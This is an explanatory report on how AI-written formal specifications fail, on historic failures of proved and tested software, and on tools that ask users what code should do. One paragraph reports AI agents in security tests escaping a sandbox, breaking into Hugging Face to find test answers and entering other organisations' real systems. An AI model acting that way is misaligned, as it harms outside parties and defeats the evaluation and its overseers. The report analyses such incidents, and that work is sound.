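Proving a program correct often failed to expose these faults. In 34 cases, Claude proved a program correct against the flawed reference, because an agent that can see a faulty condition can write a program that satisfies it.

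In 13 other problems, the reference was sound, but none of Claude's specifications matched it, because the description allowed more than one reading. Such disagreements were mostly about unusual inputs. For example, the description of HumanEval's date checker requires the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't specify whether a month or day may have a single digit.

Claude wrote at least one specification that it judged a defensible reading for 159 of the 161 problems. Sosso and colleagues inspected its reasoning and found it reliable. But Claude could prove equivalence to the reference specification for only 67 problems, and two of those proofs were vacuous because, for some inputs, no program could meet either specification. The figure of 159 is the fairer measure of Claude's skill, but a poor measure of how often users would get what they meant. Both readings of "remove duplicates" are defensible,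 for example, but a user may intend only one of them.

Sosso and colleagues also asked Claude to list every admissible reading of each problem where it hadn't yet matched the reference under the more detailed of two earlier prompts. The reference was sound for 24 of these problems, and for nine of those 24, one of up to four candidates matched it. Someone without the reference would still have had to pick the right candidate.

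### How to test a specification

A tester can check a specification much like a program, by trying examples. The specification should accept right outputs, which Lahiri calls soundness, and reject wrong ones, which Lahiri calls completeness. Ye and colleagues swap the two terms, as Barr and colleagues do for oracles.

The method needs a set of test cases, each pairing an input with its correct output. A specification is sound for these cases if it accepts every pair. To measure completeness, the tester alters each output and counts how many of the altered pairs the specification rejects. The tester can do this before anyone has written the code.

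Lahiri gives the example of a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for a method that finds the common elements of two lists, a and b. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". In outline, it has two conditions:

```dafny
ensures forall v :: v in result ==> (v in a && v in b)
ensures forall m, n :: 0 <= m < n < |result| ==> result[m] != result[n]
```

The first requires everything in the result to be in both lists, and the second rules out repeats. But neither requires the result to include every common element, so an empty list satisfies both whatever the inputs are. Replacing the first `==>` ("only if") with `<==>` ("if and only if") corrects this.

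Suppose the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]:

| Output | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | accepts | accepts |
| [2, 5] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [] | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 2] | accepts | accepts |

Both specifications are sound for this test because they accept [2, 3]. Of the five altered outputs, GPT-4's version rejects two and the corrected version rejects four. The one that the corrected version accepts, [3, 2], has the right elements in a different order. If the user doesn't care about order, accepting it is correct, and the specification should score 100% rather than 80%. Lahiri therefore treats completeness as a fraction instead of requiring a specification to reject every altered output.

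In the full evaluation, automated checks of this kind found three specifications that experts had labelled wrongly, and two with copy-and-paste inconsistencies that the experts had missed. These faults are easy to see once pointed out, which suggests that people don't read formal conditions very reliably.

Preconditions need tests too. One of Verina's tasks is to remove the element at position k from an array, counting from 0. In an array of five elements, k must be less than 5. If a model writes that k must be less than 4, nobody can remove the last element. If it writes that k must be less than 6, the program has to handle a position that doesn't exist.

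All these tests depend on someone supplying the correct outputs. If a user wants repeated common elements to stay repeated, [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2], but even the corrected specification would reject that output.

### Verified programs with little or nothing to prove

A specification can also be missing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) argues that people use "verified" for three separate properties: that the verifier accepted the program, that the proof refers to the specification, and that the specification captures what the user required.

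Their example is a method that should return the largest number in a list. In one version, a separate file contains a good definition of the right answer, named `MaxCorrect`, but the method has no `ensures` line. Dafny accepts it without ever using the definition. In another version, the method does refer to `MaxCorrect`, but the definition is far too weak. In outline, it looks like this:

```dafny
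predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For [5, 3, 7], the method wrongly returns 0, but Dafny has proved that 0 satisfies the definition. The definition would also reject -3, the right answer for [-5, -3]. In Lahiri's terms, the definition is neither complete nor sound.

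To find out how common the first fault is, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a method published by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten programs for each of HumanEval's 164 problems. For each program that Dafny accepted, they ran a simple check of whether at least one postcondition mentions a predicate or function defined in the specification.

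| Problems | Programs Dafny accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

For nearly all these programs, Dafny had proved, for example, that the program would finish and would not read past the end of an array, but not that its results were right. 92.6% of the HumanEval programs passed the original tests, but only 77.4% passed the larger set from EvalPlus, so at least a fifth of the programs Dafny accepted gave a wrong answer on some input.

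The 1.9% figure is weak evidence of how well Claude writes specifications when someone asks for one. The prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original method, included an example without a postcondition, and Claude followed it. The example did contain expected outputs, but Dafny assumes these are correct during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. The check for postconditions is purely syntactic. It rejects a useful condition such as `ensures r == 2 * x` if the condition mentions nothing from the specification, and it accepts a named predicate that is always true. But even if every postcondition Claude wrote for HumanEval was good, 94.7% of the accepted programs had none.

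Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any component without such a tie. VCG uses Claude Opus 4.7 to write specifications, code and proofs in Dafny, then translates the result into Rust. They counted a program as fully verified only if every component had passed both Dafny and the check.

| Problems | Attempts | Fully verified programs | Fully verified programs that failed hidden tests |
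|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

These failures could come from specifications that don't match the problem, from mistakes in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the code that connects each program to its tests, or from errors in the tests themselves. Vempaty and colleagues didn't determine how many failures each cause produced. They also used only one family of models.

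Vempaty and colleagues also tested the specifications more directly. They took the 1,316 fully verified programs that had passed the hidden tests on the VeriContest problems and ran further checks on them. One of these, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into a program and tries it on right and wrong outputs, much as Lahiri proposes. Only 535 of the 1,316 programs (41%) passed every check. In most of the other cases, Claude had presumably written a working program and a specification that didn't fully describe it. A user who ran the program would be satisfied, but the proof would have done little to make it right, and might not catch a mistake in a later version.

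### Judging a specification without a reference answer

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no reference specification or list of correct outputs, so several groups have tried to judge a specification by comparing it with other things the model produced.

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) compares the specification with the code in both directions. Dafny's usual proof shows that the specification allows everything the code does, and the paper adds a proof that it allows nothing else. Suppose a method returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but its only postcondition is that the result is at least a. Dafny tries to prove that any value meeting the postcondition equals the method's output. The proof fails because, if a is 3 and b is 5, for example, the postcondition allows 4 but the method returns 5.

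One collection has 2,389 problems, mostly from the programming site LeetCode. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't solve any of them in four attempts at each, though it had solved 76% of an earlier, easier collection.

Silva and colleagues turned this idea into certificates that anyone can check. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one output for some input.

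To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a short method that calls the original twice with the same input, then has Dafny try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny can't rely on the code giving the same result each time, because it verifies a call using only the called method's specification. The proof therefore succeeds only if the specification allows only one result for each input.

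To show that a specification is weak, the tool makes small changes to the program until it finds a version that still meets the specification but gives a different output. One method in VeriEquivBench calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. The benchmark had labelled its postcondition strong, but it requires only that the answer isn't negative. The tool replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepts both versions. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

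Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks and found that 85% had weak specifications. In VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled "strong" were weak. Those labels were based on what an AI model had been asked to write, first a strong specification and then a weaker version that would verify, and not on any assessment of the result. In the other benchmark, people had labelled each specification after comparing it with its description, and 19 of the 218 methods had a weak specification labelled strong.

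A weak specification can be a good one. Filliâtre's postcondition for removing duplicates is weak by this definition because it leaves the order of the result open, but it would suit a user who doesn't care about order. A strong specification can also be wrong. One in Silva and colleagues' collection allowed exactly one output for each input, but not the output that the description called for. If `keep_one` and `drop_repeated` each had a postcondition that also fixed the order, both specifications would be strong and Zeng and colleagues would give both functions full marks, though no user wants both.

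### Is agreement evidence of what the user meant?

Zeng and colleagues recognise this limit and also have a model translate the specification back into plain language, so that the user can confirm or correct it. In their experiments, however, Claude 4 judged whether the translation matched the original description, and no user took part. Lahiri also suggests comparing code, formal annotations and the comments that describe the code, as the Clover system does.

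Such comparisons can expose careless mistakes. If a model omits a case from the code but includes it in the postcondition, the proof will fail. They are much less useful for catching misunderstandings, because the model is likely to repeat the same misreading in the code, the postcondition and the summary, and all three will then match. Tests that an agent writes for its own code have the same weakness.

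Agreement among a model's code, specification and summary is evidence of what the user meant only if it is more common when the model has interpreted the request correctly. Suppose a model interprets 80 out of 100 requests correctly, and its code, specification and summary agree 95% of the time whether or not the interpretation is right. It will then produce 76 consistent sets that are right and 19 that are wrong. Of the consistent sets, 80% are right, the same share as before anyone checked for agreement.

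Comparing different models helps more, at least when the description settles the question. In the CLEVER audit, Claude's runs identified 81 flawed problems, including one with a faulty helper function. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts were not used to compile that list, also judged the reference wrong in 77 of them. They could support these verdicts with counterexamples that anyone can check against the description.

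The models agreed less about ambiguous descriptions. All three recognised two defensible readings in only 8 of the 13 problems where Claude had found them, and GPT-5.4 sometimes called the other reading a bug. Models and people can also make the same mistake. GPT-5.4's specifications matched two of the flawed references, and Kimi's matched one, because they contained the same bugs. When a request has one popular reading, several models may choose it, as three did when Trail of Bits asked them to translate `increment`. Their agreement is evidence of what most people would mean, which is often a good guide, but you can't tell from it whether a particular user meant something else.

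Disagreement between specifications may be more informative than agreement. If two specifications written from the same request accept different outputs, the request probably leaves something unspecified, and a tool can show the user an input for which they differ.

### The case for formal specifications

Optimists only need AI-written specifications to be easier to check than the code, even if they contain mistakes. In Verina, the typical specification is 4 lines long and the typical program 9. A person who wants to check `Max` can read its three lines of conditions and ignore the loop. They can also skip the invariants, because Dafny checks them. Specifications aren't always shorter, though, since Verina's longest has 62 lines and its longest program has 38. People can also get short conditions wrong, as the errors in CLEVER show. But if a model later rewrites the program to make it faster,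 the same specification still applies, and nobody has to review the new code for the properties it covers.

A partial specification can be useful too. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by AI models caught one in eight real bugs in a large collection from Java projects, including some that Daikon's inferred rules missed. A good specification can also help prevent mistakes. Ye and colleagues found that models wrote correct code more often when they had one as well as the description.

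The most complete success that Lahiri describes is 3DGen, a system that produces parsers, the parts of a program that read incoming data and reject anything with the wrong format. Mistakes in parsers are a common source of security holes. 3DGen works in three steps:

1. AI agents read the published standard for a network format and translate its English into 3D, a small language designed for describing data formats.
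2. A tool generates test data from the 3D description, and the agents use the results to correct their translation.
3. EverParse, a verified compiler, turns the description into a parser in C or Rust, with a proof that the parser follows the description and uses memory safely.

3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats, including ones used to look up web addresses and set up encrypted connections. The compiler automatically writes the parser's code and proves it correct for any 3D description.

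Parsers suit this approach unusually well because the language only has to describe data formats, and a published standard records what each format's users have agreed on. But the proof starts from the 3D description, and only tests support the translation from English into 3D. If the agents misread a sentence of the standard and the tests don't expose the mistake, the parser will provably follow the wrong format.

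## Failures of proved and tested software in use

A wrong specification or a false assumption can go unnoticed until people use the program. After a failure, investigators can look for where the checking went wrong by asking whether the program broke its specification, the specification missed what people wanted, or somebody was mistaken about the world. Investigators sometimes disagree, and some failures have more than one cause.

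### The binary search that failed on long lists

A binary search finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that can't contain the number, and repeating. In his book *Programming Pearls* (1986), the computer scientist Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct and then tested it. Joshua Bloch later wrote one for Java's standard library. Both contained the same mistake, as Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006). In Java, it looks like this:

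```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

The variables `low` and `high` mark the ends of the part still to be searched. A Java `int` can't be larger than 2,147,483,647. Suppose the list has 1.5 billion elements and the number being searched for is in the upper half. In the second round, `low` is 750,000,000 and `high` is 1,499,999,999, so their sum is over that limit. Java wraps it around to -2,044,967,297 and halves that to get -1,022,483,648. No list has an element at that position, so the program stops with an error.

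Bentley's proof assumed that this line sets the middle to the average of the two ends, rounded down. That is true of ordinary whole numbers but not of numbers stored in a fixed number of bits. The mistake affects only lists of about a billion elements or more, which were impractical in the 1980s. The Java version was about nine years old when it broke somebody's program.

In Bentley's case, the specification was fine, but an assumption about the machine was false. A Java programmer might say that the library's search broke its specification, which required it to work on any sorted array. Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) attributes the bug to programming languages' use of machine arithmetic. In Python, whose integers don't overflow, the same calculation gives the correct midpoint.

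Bloch concluded that programmers must test a program as well as prove it correct. But Bentley had tested his program, and testing it on a list long enough to expose the fault wasn't feasible at the time. A proof based on fixed-size integers would have exposed the fault, because nobody could have proved that `low + high` always stays within the limit. Bloch's repair for C also relied on a false assumption about overflow, which a reader pointed out in 2008.

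### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to keep their data consistent even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and ran the systems while a tool duplicated messages and caused disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

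| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
| The verification tools | 3 | The build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| The specifications | 2 | A server may carry out the same request twice |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang, but one could destroy data. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old one before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between the two steps lost everything in the snapshot. In another case, Verdi's verified code itself ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others, because the proof did not cover memory use.

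How to classify these 11 bugs depends on whether the connecting layer counts as part of the program. In the proofs, the layer belongs to the world outside the program, so the bugs are false assumptions about how it behaves. A customer who had lost data would count the layer as part of the program and say that the program had failed.

The bugs in the tools belong to none of the three groups, because the check itself was faulty. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the verifier's output. If a second message reported that the prover had crashed, the tool missed it and accepted the program, even if the program asserted something false. The prover did crash, because its developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

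Researchers disagree about whether an omission in IronFleet's specification is a bug. Computers often send a request again when they receive no reply, so a server needs to recognise repeats. Otherwise, a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's code did recognise repeats, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that the guarantee they had set out to prove did not include recognising repeats. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still call the omission a bug, because most people who build on such a system expect it to handle each request exactly once.

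Chapar includes a program that was supposed to check, in a photo-sharing example, that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. By mistake, the assertion checked for the post again, immediately after the program had established that it was there. The assertion could therefore never fail, and it did not test whether the photo was visible.

The most encouraging result in the table is that Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, although they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for them. Protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, are notoriously hard to implement. When they sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They suggest that a verified component is safer because a bug in its code can survive only if the specification or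 the verifier has a matching fault.

They also warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, since the unverified systems had far more features and users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objected that the verified systems should be compared with ones whose developers had put similar effort into other techniques. He wanted to know which method produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study can't show that, but the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

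Proving only the design gives weaker protection. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, discusses bugs in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Raft has a formal specification, but programmers can make mistakes or wrong assumptions when they turn it into code. Antithesis still thinks that starting without such a specification would lead to many more bugs.

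### A secure handshake that left Wi-Fi open to attack

WPA2 is a standard for encrypting Wi-Fi traffic. When a phone joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake, to set up a secret key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that each side can confirm the other's identity. In 2017, the KRACK attack (short for "key reinstallation attack") made it possible to read encrypted traffic without violating either property. It works like this:

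1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key and starts numbering the packets of data it sends.
2. The attacker blocks the phone's reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering.
4. The phone sends new packets with numbers it has already used.

The phone encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the packet's number. When a number repeats, the stream repeats too. Let p₁ and p₂ be two packets with the same number, s their shared stream and ⊕ the operation that combines bits. The attacker sees c₁ = p₁ ⊕ s and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ s. Combining these cancels s, so an attacker who knows or can guess p₁ can calculate p₂ = c₁ ⊕ c₂ ⊕ p₁ without learning the key.

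The proved properties were true, but they did not cover when, or how often, a device should install the key. Wi-Fi users want a secret key only to keep strangers from reading their messages, and the proofs left out part of that goal.

Any device that followed the standard correctly was probably vulnerable. Windows and Apple's iOS ignored repeated copies of the third message, contrary to the standard, and so escaped this form of the attack, though not every variant. A strict test of conformity would have rejected this behaviour, even though it protected users. Some Android phones were even more vulnerable because a remark in the standard suggested clearing the key from memory after installing it. When the third message arrived again, these phones installed an all-zero key.

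The requirement to install each key only once was much less obvious before the attack was discovered than it seems now. The researcher who discovered it said he had already read the relevant code a hundred times when he wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

Once people knew about the problem, they could specify it. Researchers later built a more detailed model of WPA2 in which packet numbers can repeat. The model is open to the KRACK attack without countermeasures, but the researchers proved that certain countermeasures make it secure against this attack and many similar ones.

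### A rocket and an airliner

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). The fault was in software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked.

The software was part of the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's position and movement. One of its functions aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which only Ariane 4 needed. The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large. The conversion failed and the computer shut down, as its specification required. The backup computer was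 running the same software and had already failed in the same way.

The engineers had identified seven values that might become too large for such a conversion, and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they thought that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep them small enough. This was a reasonable conclusion for Ariane 4, but it was false for Ariane 5.

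The specification was also flawed, because it omitted Ariane 5's trajectory and required a function to keep running in flight, where it no longer had a purpose. The tests couldn't expose these flaws because engineers had simulated the inertial reference system's output instead of including the real system.

In the accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, the software had a simpler task, which was to detect whether an aircraft had landed. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 touched down on a wet runway in a crosswind, right wheels first. Two systems for slowing it down did not start working for about nine seconds. These were the spoilers, panels on the wings that press the plane onto the runway, and the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forward.

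Spoilers and thrust reversers are very dangerous if they operate fully in the air, so the A320's designers made both depend on evidence that the plane was on the ground. In 1991, a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in flight, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's spoilers needed either enough weight on both main landing legs or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. Its reversers needed weight on both legs. At Warsaw, the left leg had too little weight on it, and the wheels slid on the water instead of turning fast enough. The plane ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two people. The software was only one of the causes, since the crew had outdated wind information and landed too fast.

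The software followed its conditions exactly. In Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the braking systems should work when the plane was on the ground and not before. Meeting the specification guaranteed this only if a plane had weight on both legs or fast-turning wheels soon after touching down, and that day the plane had neither.

Looser conditions would have helped at Warsaw but would have made it easier for the systems to start too early. NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 through the opposite mistake, when its software misread a sensor signal as a landing and shut down the engine during the descent. As with the moonrise at Thule, everyone agreed on what the systems should do, but the designers needed a better way for them to detect when to do it.

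AI agents can also act on a false assumption about their surroundings. Companies test how well agents can break into computer systems by placing them in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no connection to the outside world. Krentsel and colleagues describe two cases that came to light in July 2026. In one, an OpenAI model exploited a previously unknown flaw in its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to its test. In the other, a review of 141,006 test runs found three in which Anthropic's Claude models had entered other organisations' real systems. A partner had set up the environment incorrectly, and the models treated what they found as part of the exercise.

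In both cases, the testers wrongly assumed that the sandbox was closed. Krentsel and colleagues also see gaps in the requirements. In the Claude tests, for example, nobody had told the models to stop and ask when their surroundings didn't match the description. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, so a careful agent should have had reason for doubt.

### Surveys of spacecraft software

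Surveys can show better than single cases how often requirements are to blame. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined the safety-related errors that engineers found while testing the software of two NASA spacecraft, 87 for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. The engineers found them before the software was in use, but late enough that Lutz wanted to know how they had gone unnoticed for so long.

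For each error, she identified the fault in the program, then the human mistake behind it, and finally the weakness in the project that had made the mistake likely. Judged only by the fault in the program, about half of the errors (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo) were cases in which the software did something its requirements didn't allow.

Such faults occurred mainly because developers had misunderstood or failed to recognise a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type, the requirement was missing altogether. Faults in how parts of the system worked together usually came from poor communication between teams, such as the software developers and the engineers responsible for the whole spacecraft. The same error can therefore count as a programming mistake or a requirements problem, depending on how far back the investigator traces its causes.

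Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* surveys 55 failures and close calls in use from 1962 to 2023, most of them in spaceflight. In 85% of them, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, so a tester who looked only for crashes would have missed most of the faults. None came from a compiler, a programming language or an operating system. Prokop classed 16% as traditional programming errors. In 40%, code was missing, usually because nobody had foreseen a situation or written a requirement for it.

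These categories depend on judgement. Prokop counts the Ariane 5 failure as a programming error with no missing code, but the Inquiry Board blamed errors in both specification and design, and a few lines of code to limit the value would have prevented the failure. Prokop also remarks that in all 55 incidents the software arguably did exactly what its programmers had told it to do.

Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, found that several spacecraft accident reports implicated the software but never examined its development. Without that history, investigators sometimes cannot tell whether a programmer misread a requirement or never received one.

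Prokop mentions the F-22 fighter, whose software failed when the aircraft crossed the international date line on its first overseas deployment in 2007. After the failure, anyone could write a requirement that the software handle the date line. Prokop doubts that requirements in practice are ever detailed enough to cover every such case, and suggests that a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the problem. The pilots wanted their navigation to keep working, but that doesn't mean anyone could have listed the date line in advance.

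Some requirements become necessary only after software is in use. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, studied changes that engineers made to the software requirements of seven spacecraft after problems in flight. The earlier requirements had rarely been incorrect. The engineers mostly added new ones to handle rare events or compensate for failing hardware. In many of these cases, it would be unfair to call the original software wrong, because the hardware it was written for had changed.

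The percentages in these surveys don't show how likely checked software is to fail. Prokop included an incident only if the software had behaved unexpectedly and could perhaps have been written differently, so that survey leaves out every flight on which the software worked. If 40% of failures involve missing code, the failure rate could still be one flight in ten or one in ten thousand. The surveys also don't compare proof with testing. If proofs prevented most programming errors, requirements and assumptions would account for a larger share of the remaining failures, even if they caused the same number as before.

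### The record of seL4

Software successes are harder to count than failures, because software that works rarely prompts an inquiry. One of the best-documented successes is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that isolates other programs from one another. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification allows. Among other things, this means the code never writes past the end of an array or uses a null pointer, two of the most common sources of security holes in C programs.

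The researchers later reduced the number of assumptions by extending the proof to the machine code for some processors, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. They also proved that, if the system is set up correctly, one program can't read or change another's data without permission. That guarantee is close to the reason people choose seL4.

The hardware still has to behave as the model describes, and the proof that programs can't read each other's data doesn't rule out timing leaks, where one program learns something from how long an operation takes. The proof also took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing new tools and methods, so it is a good example of why Jones wanted to compare techniques at equal cost.

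The American defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 on an unmanned helicopter built by Boeing. It gave a team of professional attackers full control of the helicopter's camera software, which ran on the same computer as more important programs. The attackers could crash the camera software, but they couldn't break out of it to interfere with the rest of the system.

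## Experiments that ask the user what the code should do

Investigators usually learn what a program should have done after it has failed. A developer or an AI agent can sometimes find out sooner by asking the person who wants the program. For example, a user can say which list they expect "remove duplicates" to return. Researchers have measured how much a few questions help and how reliable the answers are.

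### How TiCoder chooses its questions

People find it easier to judge an example than to state a rule, so a tool called TiCoder asks them about examples. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced it, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested it with programmers. It works like this:

1. The user describes a function in English.
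2. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each with an input and an expected output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and picks the test that splits the candidates most evenly.
4. The user says whether the expected output is right, or that the function isn't meant to handle that input. In one version, a user who rejects an output also types the correct one.
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict the answer, then asks about another test or stops.
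6. The user receives the remaining candidates in ranked order, along with the tests they approved.

In an example from Lahiri, a user asks for a function that finds the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder first asks whether [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], and the user says yes. It then asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user wants each shared number only once, so they say no, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats.

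Only the question about [2, 2] separates the two readings. TiCoder scores a test as min(a, b) / max(a, b), where a is the number of candidates that pass it and b is the number that fail. Suppose two of five candidates return [2, 2] and the other three return [2]. The test scores 2/3, and either answer from the user removes at least two candidates. All five return [2, 3] for the other pair of lists, so that test scores 0 and a "yes" removes no candidates, although the user can keep the test to check later versions.

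A user who answers "no" to [2, 2] rejects that output without saying that [2] is right, so TiCoder would also keep a program that returns an empty list. Typing the correct output would rule that program out.

To find out how many questions are worth asking, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with each problem's reference solution, which always gives the answer that the benchmark expects. They used HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems from Google. For each problem, the model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests. The table shows how often the top-ranked program was correct when the model was GPT-4-32k, an older OpenAI model:

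| Questions answered | MBPP, yes or no | MBPP, with corrections | HumanEval, yes or no | HumanEval, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 61% | 61% |
| 1 | 82% | 85% | 76% | 81% |
| 5 | 84% | 86% | 79% | 83% |

Most of the improvement comes with the first question. Further questions can't add much, because for 13% of the MBPP problems and 11% of the HumanEval problems none of the 100 programs was correct. Some of the improvement may come from ranking rather than from the user's answers. TiCoder also ranks programs by how many of the model's own tests they pass, which it could do without a user, but the zero-question figures are for a program picked at random.

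### The study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder with 15 people. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but nine of them came from universities. In each of three tasks, the participants had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. GPT-3.5 had written the four wrong ones. In one task, the participants saw all five programs immediately. In another, they first judged two tests, and TiCoder removed the programs that contradicted their answers. In the remaining task, they typed the expected outputs for two tests.

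| | No questions | Judging two tests | Typing two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental effort, from 0 to 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. Each percentage is based on at most 15 answers. TiCoder also shortened the list of programs, so anyone who judged both tests correctly had only three or four left to choose from. That would raise the success rate of a random guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%, far too little to explain the result.

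A more serious limitation is that the participants didn't need any of these programs themselves. The right answers came from the benchmark, and the researchers explained the task to anyone who was unsure. The study therefore shows that examples help people apply somebody else's description. Someone who needs a program for their own purpose might know better what they want, or might not have decided yet.

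One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the output 0 approved it. When the participants had to type the output, half typed 3, the first gap inside the list. People may recognise a right answer more easily than they produce one, or they may tend to approve what they see. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might have approved a 3 as well. In another task, however, both tests had wrong outputs, and everyone who judged them said so.

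If the user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip a question. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) try to prevent wrong answers with Socrates, a tool that describes a few possible behaviours and lets the user choose one. Socrates found the intended program more reliably than earlier methods that asked people to label examples. But the options may not include the behaviour the user wants.

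### Asking about design decisions

TiCoder handles one function at a time. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about larger changes. Its tool, Aporia, asks the user yes-or-no questions, such as whether a paper's authors should know who reviewed it. It shows arguments for both answers and links to relevant code, keeps a list of the user's decisions, and writes tests for each one.

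Fourteen programmers each made two changes to a website for managing academic conferences, one with Aporia and one with the coding agent Claude Code. Both tools used the same underlying model. The instructions were deliberately open-ended; one task was to control who could see which details of a submitted paper.

Participants made about 13 times as many decisions in reply to questions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and three times as many decisions in total. Nine said Aporia had raised points they hadn't thought of. Afterwards, everyone described from memory what their program did. These descriptions contradicted the code on 4.7% of points with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. For instance, one Aporia user wrote that people unconnected with a paper could see nothing, but the program let them open the PDF.

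Seven participants who used Claude Code began to doubt their design only when they had to describe it. Yet Claude Code users didn't find the work harder, and they reported about the same mental effort. People who are never asked a question may not realise there was anything to decide.

Asking more questions did not always help. Four participants found some of Aporia's questions irrelevant, and one admitted clicking "yes" on some of them without thinking much. Most participants didn't look closely at the tests. They used the list of decisions as a checklist and tried the website by hand, so they judged its behaviour directly, much as TiCoder's users judge outputs.

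### Choices that models make without asking

An agent has to notice that a request is unclear before it can ask about it. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, HumanEvalComm, in which models given ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete descriptions usually wrote code instead of asking.

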